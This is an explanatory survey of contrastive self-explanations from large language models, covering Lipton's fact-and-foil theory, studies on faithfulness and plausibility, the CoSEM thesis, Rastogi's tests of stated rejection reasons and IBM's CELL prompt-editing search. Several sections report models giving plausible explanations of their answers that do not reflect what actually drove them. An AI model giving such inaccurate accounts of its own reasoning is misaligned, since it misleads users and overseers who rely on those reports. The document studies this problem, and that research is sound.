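# Contrastive self-explanations from large language models: whether models can give them, and how to judge them

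## What is a contrastive explanation, and when is it a self-explanation?

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?". For a large language model, it explains why the model gave one answer rather than another. It is also a self-explanation if the same model wrote it in reply to a prompt. Anyone who uses a chatbot can get one by asking a follow-up question, but it is much harder to find out whether the explanation accurately describes the model and whether it helps the reader.

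Suppose a one-sentence film review reads, "The cast is superb and the score is lovely, but the story drags and the ending makes no sense." A user asks a model to label the review positive or negative, and the model answers "negative". The user then asks why. Depending on how the question is worded, the model might write any of the following.

- A plain list of reasons: "The text gives an opinion of a film. It praises the cast and the score. It complains that the story drags and that the ending makes no sense."
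- A verbal contrast, which is a self-explanation in prose that sets one label against the other: "Negative rather than positive, because the complaints outweigh the praise."
- A self-generated counterfactual, which is an edited input that, by the model's own account, would have changed its answer: "The label would have been positive if the review had read: The cast is superb and the score is lovely, and the story grips and the ending makes sense."

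### Fact and foil

The model's answer is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. Here the fact is "negative" and the foil is "positive". Both terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose paper *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) defends the view that explaining an event means giving its causes.

An obvious difficulty for that view is that an event has many causes, and not all of them explain it. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but ordinarily only the spark explains it. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that which cause explains an event depends on what the questioner contrasts the event with. An Indian peasant may blame a famine on drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames it on the government's failure to store food. They need not disagree, because the drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years,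 and the failure to store food explains why the famine is in India rather than in some other country.

On Lipton's own account, which resembles a controlled experiment, we explain a contrast by citing a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Suppose Smith contracts paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, the syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill. If Jones had it too, it still caused Smith's illness but does not explain the contrast. Lipton prefers this to David Lewis's account, which requires only a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis once went to Monash University rather than to Oxford. Lewis's account implies that the invitation from Monash explains the choice even if Oxford had also invited him, which seems wrong.

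Naming a foil shortens an explanation, because the explanation can leave out whatever the fact and the foil share. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a hiring decision. A person gets a job partly because she applied for it, but she would also have applied if she had been rejected, so her application doesn't explain why she was hired rather than turned down. If the foil is instead another candidate with the same degree, the explanation can omit the degree too. In the film example, the plain list includes the point that the text gives an opinion of a film. The verbal contrast omits this point, which supports "positive" and "negative" equally.

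Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) did much to bring the idea into AI research. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another that they had expected (the foil). A complete causal history would be too much for them to take in. His running example is a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. To explain why a picture shows a beetle rather than a spider, the program can cite the six legs and leave out the eyes, wings and stinger, which a full account of what makes it a beetle would include. Miller adds that the foil is also useful in practice because it shows which part of the model the person does not understand.

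The correct explanation can change with the foil even when the fact stays the same. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2, an early language model, the words "Can you stop the dog from", and the model continued with "barking". Their measurements suggested that "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking". An explanation that mentioned both words without a foil would not have separated these two effects.

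People usually leave the foil unsaid. When asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton answered that that was where the money was. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, point out that he explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, when the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. They gave people 15 short scenes, each ending in a why-question, and asked which of three foils the questioner had in mind. The choices correlated most strongly (0.82) with what a separate group thought could have happened instead. Four language models then did the same task. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched the human participants' most frequent choice on 12 scenes and GPT-5.2's on 10, while two much smaller models matched on 6 and 5, about what guessing would give. So even a capable model can still answer the wrong question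 when asked only "why?", and naming the foil in the prompt removes that ambiguity.

The film review hardly raises this problem, because with two labels the only alternative to "negative" is "positive". The problem returns if we add a third label, "mixed". An answer to "why negative rather than mixed?" would have to explain why the praise for the cast and the score counted for so little, and "the story drags" does not explain that. Not everyone accepts that every why-question has an implied foil. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea and hold that people sometimes ask simply because they are curious how a fact came about. Experiments can partly settle whether people's own reasons are contrastive.

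### Reasons and predictions

The word "counterfactual" causes some confusion in this literature, since a foil is also something that did not happen. Miller reserves "counterfactual" for an imagined case in which a cause is missing and "foil" for an imagined outcome. Yin and Neubig distinguish contrastive from counterfactual explanations by the question each answers: why the model produces the fact instead of the foil for a given input *x*, or how to change *x* to make the model more likely to produce the foil. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the two are distinct when there are many classes, but the distinction blurs when there are only two. In the film review example, any edit that moves the label off "negative" moves it onto "positive".

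The difference matters even with two labels when someone wants to check a self-explanation. The verbal contrast gives the reason that the complaints outweigh the praise, and no single observation would show whether that is true. A user could test it by, for example, deleting one complaint and asking for the label again. But the explanation does not specify how much deletion should be enough to change the label, so a surprising result could always mean that the user chose the wrong test.

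The counterfactual is a prediction that the model will label the edited review "positive". To test it, the user pastes the edited review into a new conversation, where the earlier answer cannot influence the model, and asks for a label. If the model answers "negative", the explanation was wrong about the model's behaviour, however sensible it looked. *Mind the Gap* (Randl et al., 2025) shows that such failures occur.

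Lipton's essay helps explain the purpose of the edited review. His account works smoothly when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones, but he concedes that it is harder to apply when there is only one, as when the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls. A single review with a single label is also a single case. Ideally, Lipton says, we would compare an instance with itself in a world where the effect did not occur. Since nobody can observe that world, we find or construct a double in this one. The edited review is a constructed double. Language models suit this method unusually well because anyone can run the model again on nearly the same text, whereas we can't observe what would have happened to Smith without syphilis.

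A successful prediction shows that the edited review gets the label "positive", but not which words produced "negative" in the original. The edit changed "but" to "and", changed "drags" to "grips" and removed "no", and perhaps one of those changes alone would have changed the label.

### What black-box access gives up

A user needs only black-box access to get the three explanations of the film review and try out the edited version. Black-box access means that the user can send prompts to a model and read its outputs, but can't see its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the intermediate values computed on the way to an answer) or its gradients (which measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly). Most users, and often researchers, have only this kind of access. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large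 Language Models faithful?*, observe that many models are available only through an interface for queries. They add that nobody has the true explanation to compare a model's explanation with. Better access would not obviously solve that problem.

Jacovi and colleagues use access to the model's internals. They take the list of numbers that encodes a text and project it onto the one direction that separates the fact from the foil, which discards whatever supports both equally. Yin and Neubig score each input word by how much it raises the model's output for the fact relative to the foil. They compute this score either from gradients or by comparing the outputs with and without the word.

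Both methods cancel out the shared causes arithmetically. A self-explanation doesn't guarantee this, because the user asks for a contrast in words and the model replies in words, which may not describe how it weighed the evidence. But the user gets an explanation in ordinary prose, and any model that can hold a conversation can provide one. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) proposes a method that explains a model's response contrastively using only queries. Because the method doesn't rely on the model's own account, its explanations are not self-explanations.

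### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is plausible if it seems right to people, and faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-explanations are highly plausible but their faithfulness is questionable, and that their plausibility can hide a lack of faithfulness.

Suppose the film review had also named the film, and the model's training data contained many bad reviews of it. The model might then answer "negative" from the title alone but still write that the complaints outweigh the praise. Most readers would find that explanation convincing, though it would be false. The example is invented but plausible, since Herrewijnen and colleagues point to models that still predict a sentiment after researchers have removed every sentiment-bearing word from the text. An explanation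 can also be accurate but unconvincing. "Negative, because the sentence contains the word *but*" might accurately describe some model, and most readers would think it silly.

A self-explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model generates its explanation by the same process that generates its answers, and that it has no access to information about how that process went. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer it is supposed to explain. Plausibility is easier to achieve, because developers optimise models to write coherent and helpful text. The result may be what Miller's survey calls a justification, which explains why a decision is good but need not describe how anyone reached it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that demand for friendly interfaces pushes developers towards more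 plausible explanations, possibly at the expense of faithful ones. This puts those who rely on the answer at risk, since people often find a self-explanation persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong.

Researchers disagree about how far faithfulness can be tested from outside the model. Madsen and colleagues use self-consistency checks, which test whether a model then behaves as its explanation implies, and find that the results depend on the kind of explanation, the model and the task. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests based on altered inputs suit language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change a label. Text that a model wrote may also contain patterns that the model responds to for reasons unrelated to its original decision.

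These objections seem strongest against treating a passed test as proof of faithfulness. They are a much weaker defence of an explanation that fails. If the model labels the edited film review "negative" on all ten runs, a point about commas doesn't justify the claim that the label would have been "positive".

A faithful explanation may still be too technical or too far from a user's task to help, so explanations need other criteria too. Kargul (2024) scores contrastive self-explanations on generality, relevance, usefulness and readability in *Contrastive Self-Explanation Method (CoSEM)*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Generality can mean either how general the explanation's wording is compared with the input (such as "the plot is weak" for the input "the story drags") or how many other inputs the explanation covers. Relevance is whether the explanation uses the parts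 of the input that bear on the choice between fact and foil. Usefulness is whether it helps a person understand the model, predict its behaviour or make a decision. Readability is how easy the text is to read and follow.

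## What happens when a model is asked why it answered A and not B?

A user can ask the model to explain the contrast in words by typing "Why negative rather than positive?" after it labels the film review. The user could also ask for reasons before the label, let the model choose the foil (the alternative to contrast with its answer), or paste the review and its label into a new conversation. Each choice changes what the explanation can be evidence of, and some can also change the answer.

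### Before or after the answer

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes a typical answer-first prompt, which has the model answer a yes-or-no question and then write a justification that ends by repeating the answer. The paper also uses a chain-of-thought prompt, which has the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

If a model answers first and explains afterward, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer, but the answer may shape the explanation. A language model generates each word from the text so far. By the time it writes "because", that text already includes the label "negative", and a fluent continuation will support the label regardless of why the model chose it. If the label had been "positive", the same prompt would probably have led the model to cite the praise for the cast and the score.

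If the explanation comes first, the model generates its answer from text that includes the explanation, so the explanation may be one of the answer's causes. But it may not be an important one, and the model might have answered differently without it. That is a problem for someone who wants to know why a model labels thousands of reviews as it does when nobody asks for reasons. The prompt also has to mention both candidate answers, because neither is the fact or the foil until the model has answered.

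### Contrasts written to improve the answer

Explaining before answering makes more sense when the aim is a better answer. In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) had language models contrast two candidate answers to commonsense questions. In one question, someone has bought peanuts and raisins, wants the sweeter snack, and eats "the ___". The answer depends on knowing that peanuts are salty and raisins are sweet, which the text never mentions.

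The researchers first had ten annotators answer 100 questions and explain their choices in their own words. The annotators explicitly contrasted the two answers in 76% of the examples from Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences like the one about raisins, and in 64% of those from PIQA, a set of questions about physical tasks. The researchers then extracted templates such as "P are __ while Q are __" from a larger batch of human explanations.

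The method has four steps:

1. Fill the blank in the question with something neutral, such as a pronoun, so that the text doesn't give away the answer.
2. Put the two candidates into a template, in random order, and have one language model (the explainer) fill the remaining gaps. Repeat with other templates.
3. Have a second model, GPT2-XL, score each candidate together with each explanation. The score is (1/*k*) log P(*t*), where *t* is the question with the candidate filled in, followed by the explanation, P(*t*) is the probability that GPT2-XL gives to that text, and *k* is its length.
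4. Add up each candidate's scores over all the explanations and choose the candidate with the higher total.

Without any explanation or further training, GPT2-XL got 54.8% of the Winogrande questions right, little better than chance. An earlier method called self-talk, in which a model asks and answers clarifying questions, raised this to 55.1%, and contrasts from the largest explainer, T5-11B, raised it to 60.3%. On PIQA the three figures were 62.6%, 69.5% and 73.4%. T5-11B is about seven times the size of the model that wrote the self-talk, but size can't fully explain its advantage, because an explainer half the size of the self-talk model also beat it on both datasets. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on the task, the gain from explanations shrank, with Winogrande accuracy rising only from 77.9% without them to 79.6% with the best contrasts.

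Crowd workers found 42.8% of the Winogrande contrasts helpful, against 22.5% of the self-talk explanations. The gap was smaller on PIQA, at 32.8% against 27.7%. The sample favoured the contrasts because it came from questions that the contrastive method answered correctly and GPT2-XL alone did not. Even in this sample, workers judged only 43.0% of the Winogrande contrasts and 39.4% of the PIQA contrasts factually correct, so a contrast can apparently accompany a right answer, and perhaps help produce it, without being true.

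Paranjape and colleagues also tested how far GPT2-XL relied on the contrasts by swapping the two candidates to give, for example, "raisins are salty while peanuts are sweet". For Winogrande, crowd workers judged that the swap made the other answer more likely in 66.9% of cases. The model's accuracy with T5-11B's contrasts dropped from 60.3% to 57.6%, whereas it would have dropped to 39.7% if the swap had reversed all the model's answers. When the researchers hid the candidates' names from a trained GPT2-XL, adding the contrast raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.4%, so the contrasts did contain usable information. But with the names visible, the model seems to have made limited use of it.

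*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a similar test. A model rewrites an explanation to support a different answer, and a second prompt includes the rewritten explanation with the question. Because this prompt asks for the best answer "based on the explanation", a changed answer may show only that the model follows instructions.

None of these contrasts from 2021 is a self-explanation in the sense used here, because one model wrote the explanation and another chose the answer. Paranjape and colleagues treated accuracy as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, which is reasonable if the explanation is meant to supply missing knowledge. Chen, Xu and colleagues pursue the same aim in *Distinguish Before Answer* by turning facts from knowledge bases into contrasts between candidate answers. But accuracy is the wrong standard for explaining an answer already given.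 If a model labels a glowing review "negative" because it misread a joke, a good explanation reveals the misreading, while a good argument for "positive" doesn't explain why the model chose "negative".

### Choosing the foil

With more than two labels, someone has to choose the foil. If the user names it, this removes the ambiguity that Besch and Gerstenberg studied, but the user may ask about an alternative that the model never came close to giving. The model will still write a reason, and its wording may not reveal that the alternative was never a close one.

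The model, rather than the questioner, can choose the foil. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave open models questions with several candidate answers, each with a short profile, and asked which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, a contrastive rejection appeared in 72.5% of cases when he asked for one and in 20.8% when he didn't. The models' accuracy was the same either way, at about 68%. With or without the request, the model said that a profile lacked something it contained in about 32% of the specific rejections.

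In the main runs with four and six candidates, the models gave the foil they named roughly twice the probability of another candidate that they hadn't mentioned. The user may therefore learn from the model's foil which alternative was a serious one, even when the model's reason for rejecting it is wrong. But the user may be puzzled by a different alternative. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* instead uses the answer a person would probably have given as the foil.

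One can also avoid choosing a foil by covering all of them. For questions with five possible answers, Paranjape and colleagues generated a contrast for each of the ten pairs. Explaining an answer already given would need only four contrasts, one for each foil, though a reader may not want four explanations.

A badly chosen foil can make a correct explanation useless. Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?*, compared 14 prompting techniques on ten software engineering tasks, using four models. For each task, they then gave each model the definitions of the best and worst techniques, along with four examples in which the best one had done much better, and asked why it had worked better. Two researchers sorted the replies by hand. The most common reasons were structured guidance (32% of the total), worked examples in the prompt (22%) and efficiency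 (18%).

These contrasts are between two prompts rather than two answers, so they are only loosely related to the verbal contrast. The models were also told which technique had won, and could have drawn much of their explanation from the definitions. But the study still illustrates the problem with foils. In bug fixing, the best technique scored 36.02 on average and the worst 16.45, and the models' explanations for the gap cited worked examples and robustness. A plain instruction with no special technique scored 36.26, so the best technique had no advantage over it. The explanations may be right about why the best technique beat the worst, but a programmer choosing a prompt needs to know how it compares with the plain instruction.

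### The same conversation or a new one

When a user asks a follow-up question in the same conversation, it is clear which answer they mean. But a question like "Why not positive?" looks much like an objection to that answer, so the model may change the label or apologise for it when the user only wanted the reason.

In a new conversation, the user must paste in the review and the label, and can present them neutrally or even as another system's work. This removes the pressure to stand by an earlier answer, but it also makes the explanation less of a self-explanation, because the model is commenting on a label it was given, as any other model could. If a different model writes much the same contrast for the same review and label, the explanation probably draws on general knowledge of film reviews, and we learn little from it about the first model in particular. The same may be true of an explanation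 written in the original conversation, but it is harder to notice there.

It is better to check an explanation in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may keep that answer just to stay consistent.

### CoSEM

The most direct study of verbal contrasts as self-explanations is Kargul's master's thesis of September 2024, which develops a method called CoSEM. Language models first generate contrastive self-explanations for tasks that include film reviews and medical diagnoses. Kargul then assesses the explanations with automatic measures and a user study. He concludes that language models can generate effective contrastive self-explanations.

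The thesis's abstract reports a result on each of the four qualities it scores:

- Generality: a lexical analysis, which compares words, found that the explanations were no less general than the texts they explained. A semantic analysis, which compares meanings, found that more complex models generalised more consistently.
- Relevance: some models, Llama3-8B among them, did very well at including relevant information from the input.
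- Usefulness: in the user study, the explanations of some models, again including Llama3-8B, helped people understand the contrast.
- Readability: users found explanations on general topics, such as film reviews, more readable than those on specialised ones, such as medical diagnoses.

The abstract omits the number of participants, the prompt wording, the definitions of the measures and the names of the other models. So it is unclear how large these effects are, and whether "helped" means that people made better predictions or that they said they understood.

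Two of the results are weaker than they may seem. An explanation that copied phrases from the review would also be no less general than the review. And the difference in readability gives little reason to think that the models explained diagnoses badly, because a diagnosis is hard to explain without medical terms, and that could account for the difference.

Kargul also acknowledges that contrast is hard to evaluate semantically. The swapped templates of Paranjape and colleagues suggest one reason. "Peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet" and its reverse have the same words and subject, so a measure of similarity in meaning may rate them as close, although they support opposite answers. An automatic measure might likewise show that an explanation is about the film's story and ending, but not that these favour "negative" over "positive". The user study is therefore the main evidence on whether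 the explanations are truly contrastive.

CoSEM's four qualities also leave out faithfulness, so a contrast that misdescribes the model's decision might score well on all four. An explanation can improve on such qualities while becoming less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that a rationale-guided prompt made the models' counterfactual edits smaller and closer to the evidence people pick out, but less faithful.

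CoSEM supports only the claim that some models from 2024, including a fairly small one, could write contrasts that people in one study found relevant and helpful. Later and larger models are probably no worse at this.

### Checking the stated reason

Some verbal contrasts imply a test. If a model writes that it ruled out a candidate because the profile lacks a fact, a researcher can add the fact and ask again. Rastogi did this for questions such as which of two films had the director who died later. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B rejected a 1921 film called *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010. This was false, but it supplied the fact that the model had described as missing. Asked again in a new conversation, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

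A switch like this could happen because any added sentence draws attention to a profile. As a control, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile. He also tried both sentences in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned.

With three models and four candidates per question, the missing fact led the model to choose the rejected rival on 25 questions where the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened on 7. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two sentences had the same effect on the great majority of the roughly 380 questions. With six candidates the counts were 32 and 15, and with three other models they were 10 and 6. Neither difference was statistically significant after Rastogi corrected for the number of tests he ran.

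Rastogi's strongest result, which was unrelated to the stated reason, came from questions with six candidates. Adding an irrelevant sentence switched the choice to the rejected rival but not to the unmentioned candidate on 36 questions, and did the reverse on 9. A model may switch more easily to a rival it nearly chose, whatever the added sentence contains. The missing facts also read more fluently than the irrelevant sentences, and on the third of questions where the two were closest in fluency, the effect for the first group of models was no longer significant. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision. The study is also a single preprint on small open models, so it doesn't establish how the largest current models would behave.

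He also found a parsing error. A contrastive reply names both the fact and the foil, and the program that extracted the models' choices at first recorded the rejected candidate as the chosen one in 17.1% of the replies he could check. Without the correction, he would have found six significant results instead of four.

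## Can the contrast be found by testing edited prompts instead of asking the model?

A researcher who distrusts a model's stated reasons can instead use a program that edits the prompt in many small ways, runs the model on each version and keeps an edit that changes the response. The explanation is then a pair of observations, that the original prompt produced one response and the edited prompt produced another.

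CELL, which Luss and colleagues at IBM published in 2024 and revised in February 2025, automates this search. Like a self-explanation, it needs only black-box access, so a user could choose either. Luss and colleagues also compared CELL with a model that edits its own prompts, which also tests self-explanation on free text. Most work on counterfactuals for language models uses tasks with labels instead.

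### Measuring a change in free text

In the film review example, a changed label shows that an edit has worked, but most chatbot responses have no label. Suppose the user had asked for a one-sentence opinion and the model had written, "A fine cast can't save a dull story." After one edit to the review, it writes, "The story is too dull for such good actors", which rewords the same verdict. After another, it writes, "A fine cast can save a dull story", which changes one word and reverses the verdict. An automatic search needs a way to score such differences numerically.

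Luss and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem. Let *x*₀ be the original prompt, *x* an edited prompt, and LLM(*x*) the model's response to *x*. The task is to

minimise *f*(*x*₀, *x*) subject to *g*(*x*₀, LLM(*x*₀), LLM(*x*)) ≥ δ.

Here *f* measures how far the edited prompt is from the original, *g* measures how strongly the new response contrasts with the old one, and δ is the threshold at which the difference counts as a contrast. In words, the task is to find the smallest edit that changes the response enough. For a classifier, *g* could simply be 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. For free text, Luss and colleagues use three versions of *g*:

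- Preference: a separate model estimates which of the two responses people would prefer as a reply to the original prompt. An edit succeeds if the new response is much less preferable.
- Contradiction: a natural language inference (NLI) classifier judges whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- BLEU: this formula, borrowed from machine translation, counts the word sequences that two texts share. The score is high if the responses share few of them and the edit changed little of the prompt.

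The BLEU score is the crudest of these. Using it could mean counting the two unfavourable sentences about the film as a contrast, because they share few words, and missing the reversed verdict, because its wording is nearly the same.

No version of *g* lets the user specify the foil. The foil is whatever response the search finds that scores high enough. A user can therefore ask why the model gave this response rather than one that contradicts it, but not why it recommended the plane rather than the train.

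### Trying every edit

The simpler of the two search algorithms is m-CELL, where the "m" stands for "myopic". It works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into short strings of one or more words.
2. Mask one string and have a smaller language model fill the gap.
3. Send the edited prompt to the model under study and score its response with *g*.
4. Do the same for every other string, and keep the edit with the highest score.
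5. Stop if that score reaches δ. Otherwise, start again from the edited prompt and work on the strings that are still unchanged.

IBM's *CELL Quick Start*, a worked guide to the software, applies this to Flan-T5-large, a small older model. The prompt is "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?" and the response is "Airline". The guide splits the 13-word prompt into six pairs and a single last word, so the first round takes seven queries. One edit changes "way to" to "price to", the model responds "$1,099", and the search stops because the score has passed the threshold.

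If no edit had passed, a second round would have taken six queries, a third five, and so on, for a worst case of 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28. In general, *n* strings can require up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 queries. That is practical for a short question, but a 400-word news article split into pairs of words would take 200 queries in the first round and up to 20,100 in total.

The method can also miss a small edit because it selects the best single change before searching for another. Suppose the film review gets the label "positive" only if both complaints are removed. If *g* measures only the label, all single edits score the same, so the first round doesn't show where to search next. A graded score helps if removing one complaint makes the response milder.

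### Searching on a budget

The main algorithm, CELL, sets a limit on queries in advance. It starts from several places in the prompt to edit, called seeds. An inner loop tries edits around each seed, scores the responses, drops the lower-scoring half of the seeds and spends more queries on the rest. If no edit has reached the threshold, the best one so far becomes the starting point for another round. According to IBM's *API reference*, users can set how far from an earlier edit the search may look and how much it should explore new places rather than refine edits that have already scored well.

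On the New York question, IBM gave CELL a budget of 50 queries, and it used ten. That matches a schedule of four seeds with one edit each, followed by two surviving seeds with three edits each (4 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 10). CELL found the same change from "way" to "price" that m-CELL had found with seven queries. CELL therefore doesn't save queries on a short prompt, but on the 400-word article it could finish within 50 queries, when m-CELL would be only a quarter of the way through its first round. However, CELL tries only a sample of the possible edits, so it may miss a smaller one.

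Neither algorithm guarantees the smallest edit, so a smaller one might also have changed the response.

### CELL against a model that edits its own prompts

Luss and colleagues used 500 prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of questions and chatbot replies that raise moral issues, and 500 documents from XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, open models from Meta with about 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

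The most relevant comparison for self-explanations used Llama 3.1 8B itself as the baseline. The researchers asked the model to edit a prompt so that its own response would change, then ran the edited prompt. The edit is in effect a self-generated counterfactual for free text, and the model had one attempt at it. CELL's edits produced responses that contradicted the original ones in 75 to 85% of cases, compared with 12 to 15% for the baseline.

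The number of attempts could account for most of this very large gap. CELL tries an edit, checks the response and tries another if the contrast is too weak. The baseline makes its edit without testing it. If each attempt had an independent 12 to 15% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success in 72 to 80% of cases, close to CELL's actual rate. This is only a rough guide, because some responses are harder to overturn than others, so attempts on the same prompt aren't independent. Still, it shows that a search could reach such a score even if none of its edits were better chosen than the baseline's. It would be fairer to score only CELL's first edit, or to let Llama write ten edits and keep the best.

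It is also unclear whether the scoring was independent of the search. Luss and colleagues name only one NLI classifier, nli-deberta-v3-base, and don't specify which classifier produced the contradiction rates. If the same one guided the search, CELL selected edits using the measure later used to score them. A search that keeps whatever a classifier labels a contradiction will collect the classifier's mistakes along with real contradictions. The baseline could not select edits this way. Using a second classifier or having people read a sample of the responses could have shown how much this mattered, but Luss and colleagues decided against human evaluation because of the cost.

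The paper also reports edit distances, which measure how much of the prompt changed, and flip rates. A flip rate is normally the share of edited inputs that change the model's label. Free text has no label, so the nearest equivalent to a flip is a score that passes δ. The flip rates therefore differ from the contradiction rates. A search guided by preference can pass δ with a reply that is worse than the original but doesn't contradict it, and a classifier can find a contradiction where the preference score changed too little to count as a flip.

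This kind of flip rate also depends on the threshold δ, for which Luss and colleagues give no value. The default in IBM's software is 0.5, and the examples that use preference lower it to 0.25. A lower threshold makes success easier and lets the search stop after smaller edits, so flip rates and edit distances from different thresholds aren't comparable.

### Edits that change the question

The New York example raises a more basic doubt about what the contradiction rates measure, because its two responses don't contradict each other. IBM's guide describes "$1,099" as contradicting "Airline", and *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the toolkit that now contains CELL, prints the same example with the same verdict. But a person could consistently believe that flying is the best way to get to Los Angeles and that the ticket costs $1,099. The response changed because the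 edit turned a question about transport into a question about price.

This explains almost nothing about why the model answered "Airline" and preferred flying to driving. The model would have named a price if the user had asked for one, but so would any competent system. An edit such as "from New York to Newark" would be far more informative if it changed the response to "train", because that would suggest that the distance mattered.

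The same thing happens when a preference model guides the search. In one example from IBM's *CELL for Natural Language Generation*, a user asks about the most popular activities for elementary-school-age children, and Flan-T5-large responds "play dough". CELL changes "popular activities" to "important foods", and the model responds "a balanced diet". The preference model correctly rates this as a worse answer to the original question, but it is worse only because it answers a different question. The edit is not especially small either, since it changes or deletes three of the prompt's 12 words.

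With Granite 3.3 8B, a newer IBM model, the search changed "activities" to "books" in the prompt. The original response was "Playing, reading, drawing, sports, and educational games." The new response was a list of titles that began with *Harry Potter* and broke off in the middle of *Diary of a Wimpy Kid*. The preference model scored this list as a better answer to the question about activities, which suggests that its scores are sometimes wrong.

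These demonstrations use only a few short prompts, so they don't show how many of the contradictions from Llama 3.1 were of this kind. They do show that a high rate is possible even when the explanations are uninformative. The baseline might also score low because a model that tries to keep the user's question intact while changing the answer has a harder task than a search that may replace the question.

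A user can prevent this by restricting the edits. IBM's software accepts a prompt in several parts, such as a context and a question, and lets the user specify which parts may change. In the film review example, the user would allow edits to the review but not to the instruction to label it. When the prompt is an open question with no context, only the question itself can be edited, and the method seems least suited to explanation in this case. It may still be useful for red teaming, in which testers look for prompts that make a model behave badly, because they want to find bad responses even if the edits explain nothing.

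### Changes that happen without an edit

Many chatbots choose their words partly at random. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) points out that rerunning an unchanged prompt might produce the change the search is looking for. If a chatbot sometimes answers "Train" instead of "Airline" to the same prompt, someone who tests dozens of edits will eventually see that switch by chance and attribute it to whichever edit they were testing.

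Goethals and colleagues therefore ask how an edit changes the probability of a certain kind of output, which requires several runs for each version of the prompt. Luss and colleagues report no control for random variation between runs in CELL. A simple control would be to send the original prompt again as many times as the search sends edited prompts, and count how often the classifier finds a contradiction. This is unnecessary if the model always picks its most probable next word, but the explanation then applies only to that setting.

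Goethals and colleagues also avoid the problem of scoring two free texts against each other. They add a classifier after the language model that rates each output for a single characteristic, such as toxicity, sentiment or political leaning, and treat the two together as one system. This restores a clear fact and foil because the explanation is now about, for example, why the output was toxic rather than not toxic. They mostly replace words with underscores instead of new words. In the New York prompt, this would leave "What is the best ___ to get from New York to Los Angeles?", which doesn't steer the model towards prices, though the model might still guess the missing word differently. The approach requires a reliable classifier for the characteristic, which few users who wonder about a chatbot's travel advice will have.

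### What the baseline's low score shows

Even with these qualifications, the 12 to 15% success rate means that Llama 3.1 8B usually failed to write an edit that made its new response contradict its earlier one. A user who accepted such an edit without running it would usually have been misled. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually? (2025)*, models had a target label, and in one setting their edits to natural language inference questions reached it 19% to 61% of the time, depending on the model. The two studies use different models and prompts, but a lower rate for free text is to be expected because "contradict your earlier response" is a vaguer target than a label.

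The score is much weaker evidence about whether the model has knowledge of its own behaviour, since CELL succeeds by trial and error without such knowledge. As with verbal contrasts, a test for self-knowledge would need a second model of similar ability, to see whether its edits changed Llama's responses just as often. The result also comes from one fairly small model released in 2024, and a stronger one might do much better on its first attempt.

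Other work from IBM is consistent with the CELL comparison. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, present MExGen, which alters parts of a long text and scores each part by its effect on the model's output. They report that it explains summaries and answers more faithfully than the available alternatives, including self-explanations. However, MExGen produces importance scores, not contrasts. The toolkit's own test for such scores alters parts of the input in order of their supposed importance and measures the effect on the output, which favours methods that compute importance by altering the input.

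### No stated reason

An edit that CELL returns has a clear advantage over one that a model merely proposes, because CELL has already tested it. Apart from the random variation that Goethals and colleagues describe, the edited prompt does produce the reported response, whereas a self-explanation can be wrong about what its edit would produce. But CELL took ten queries even for a 13-word question, while a self-explanation takes one.

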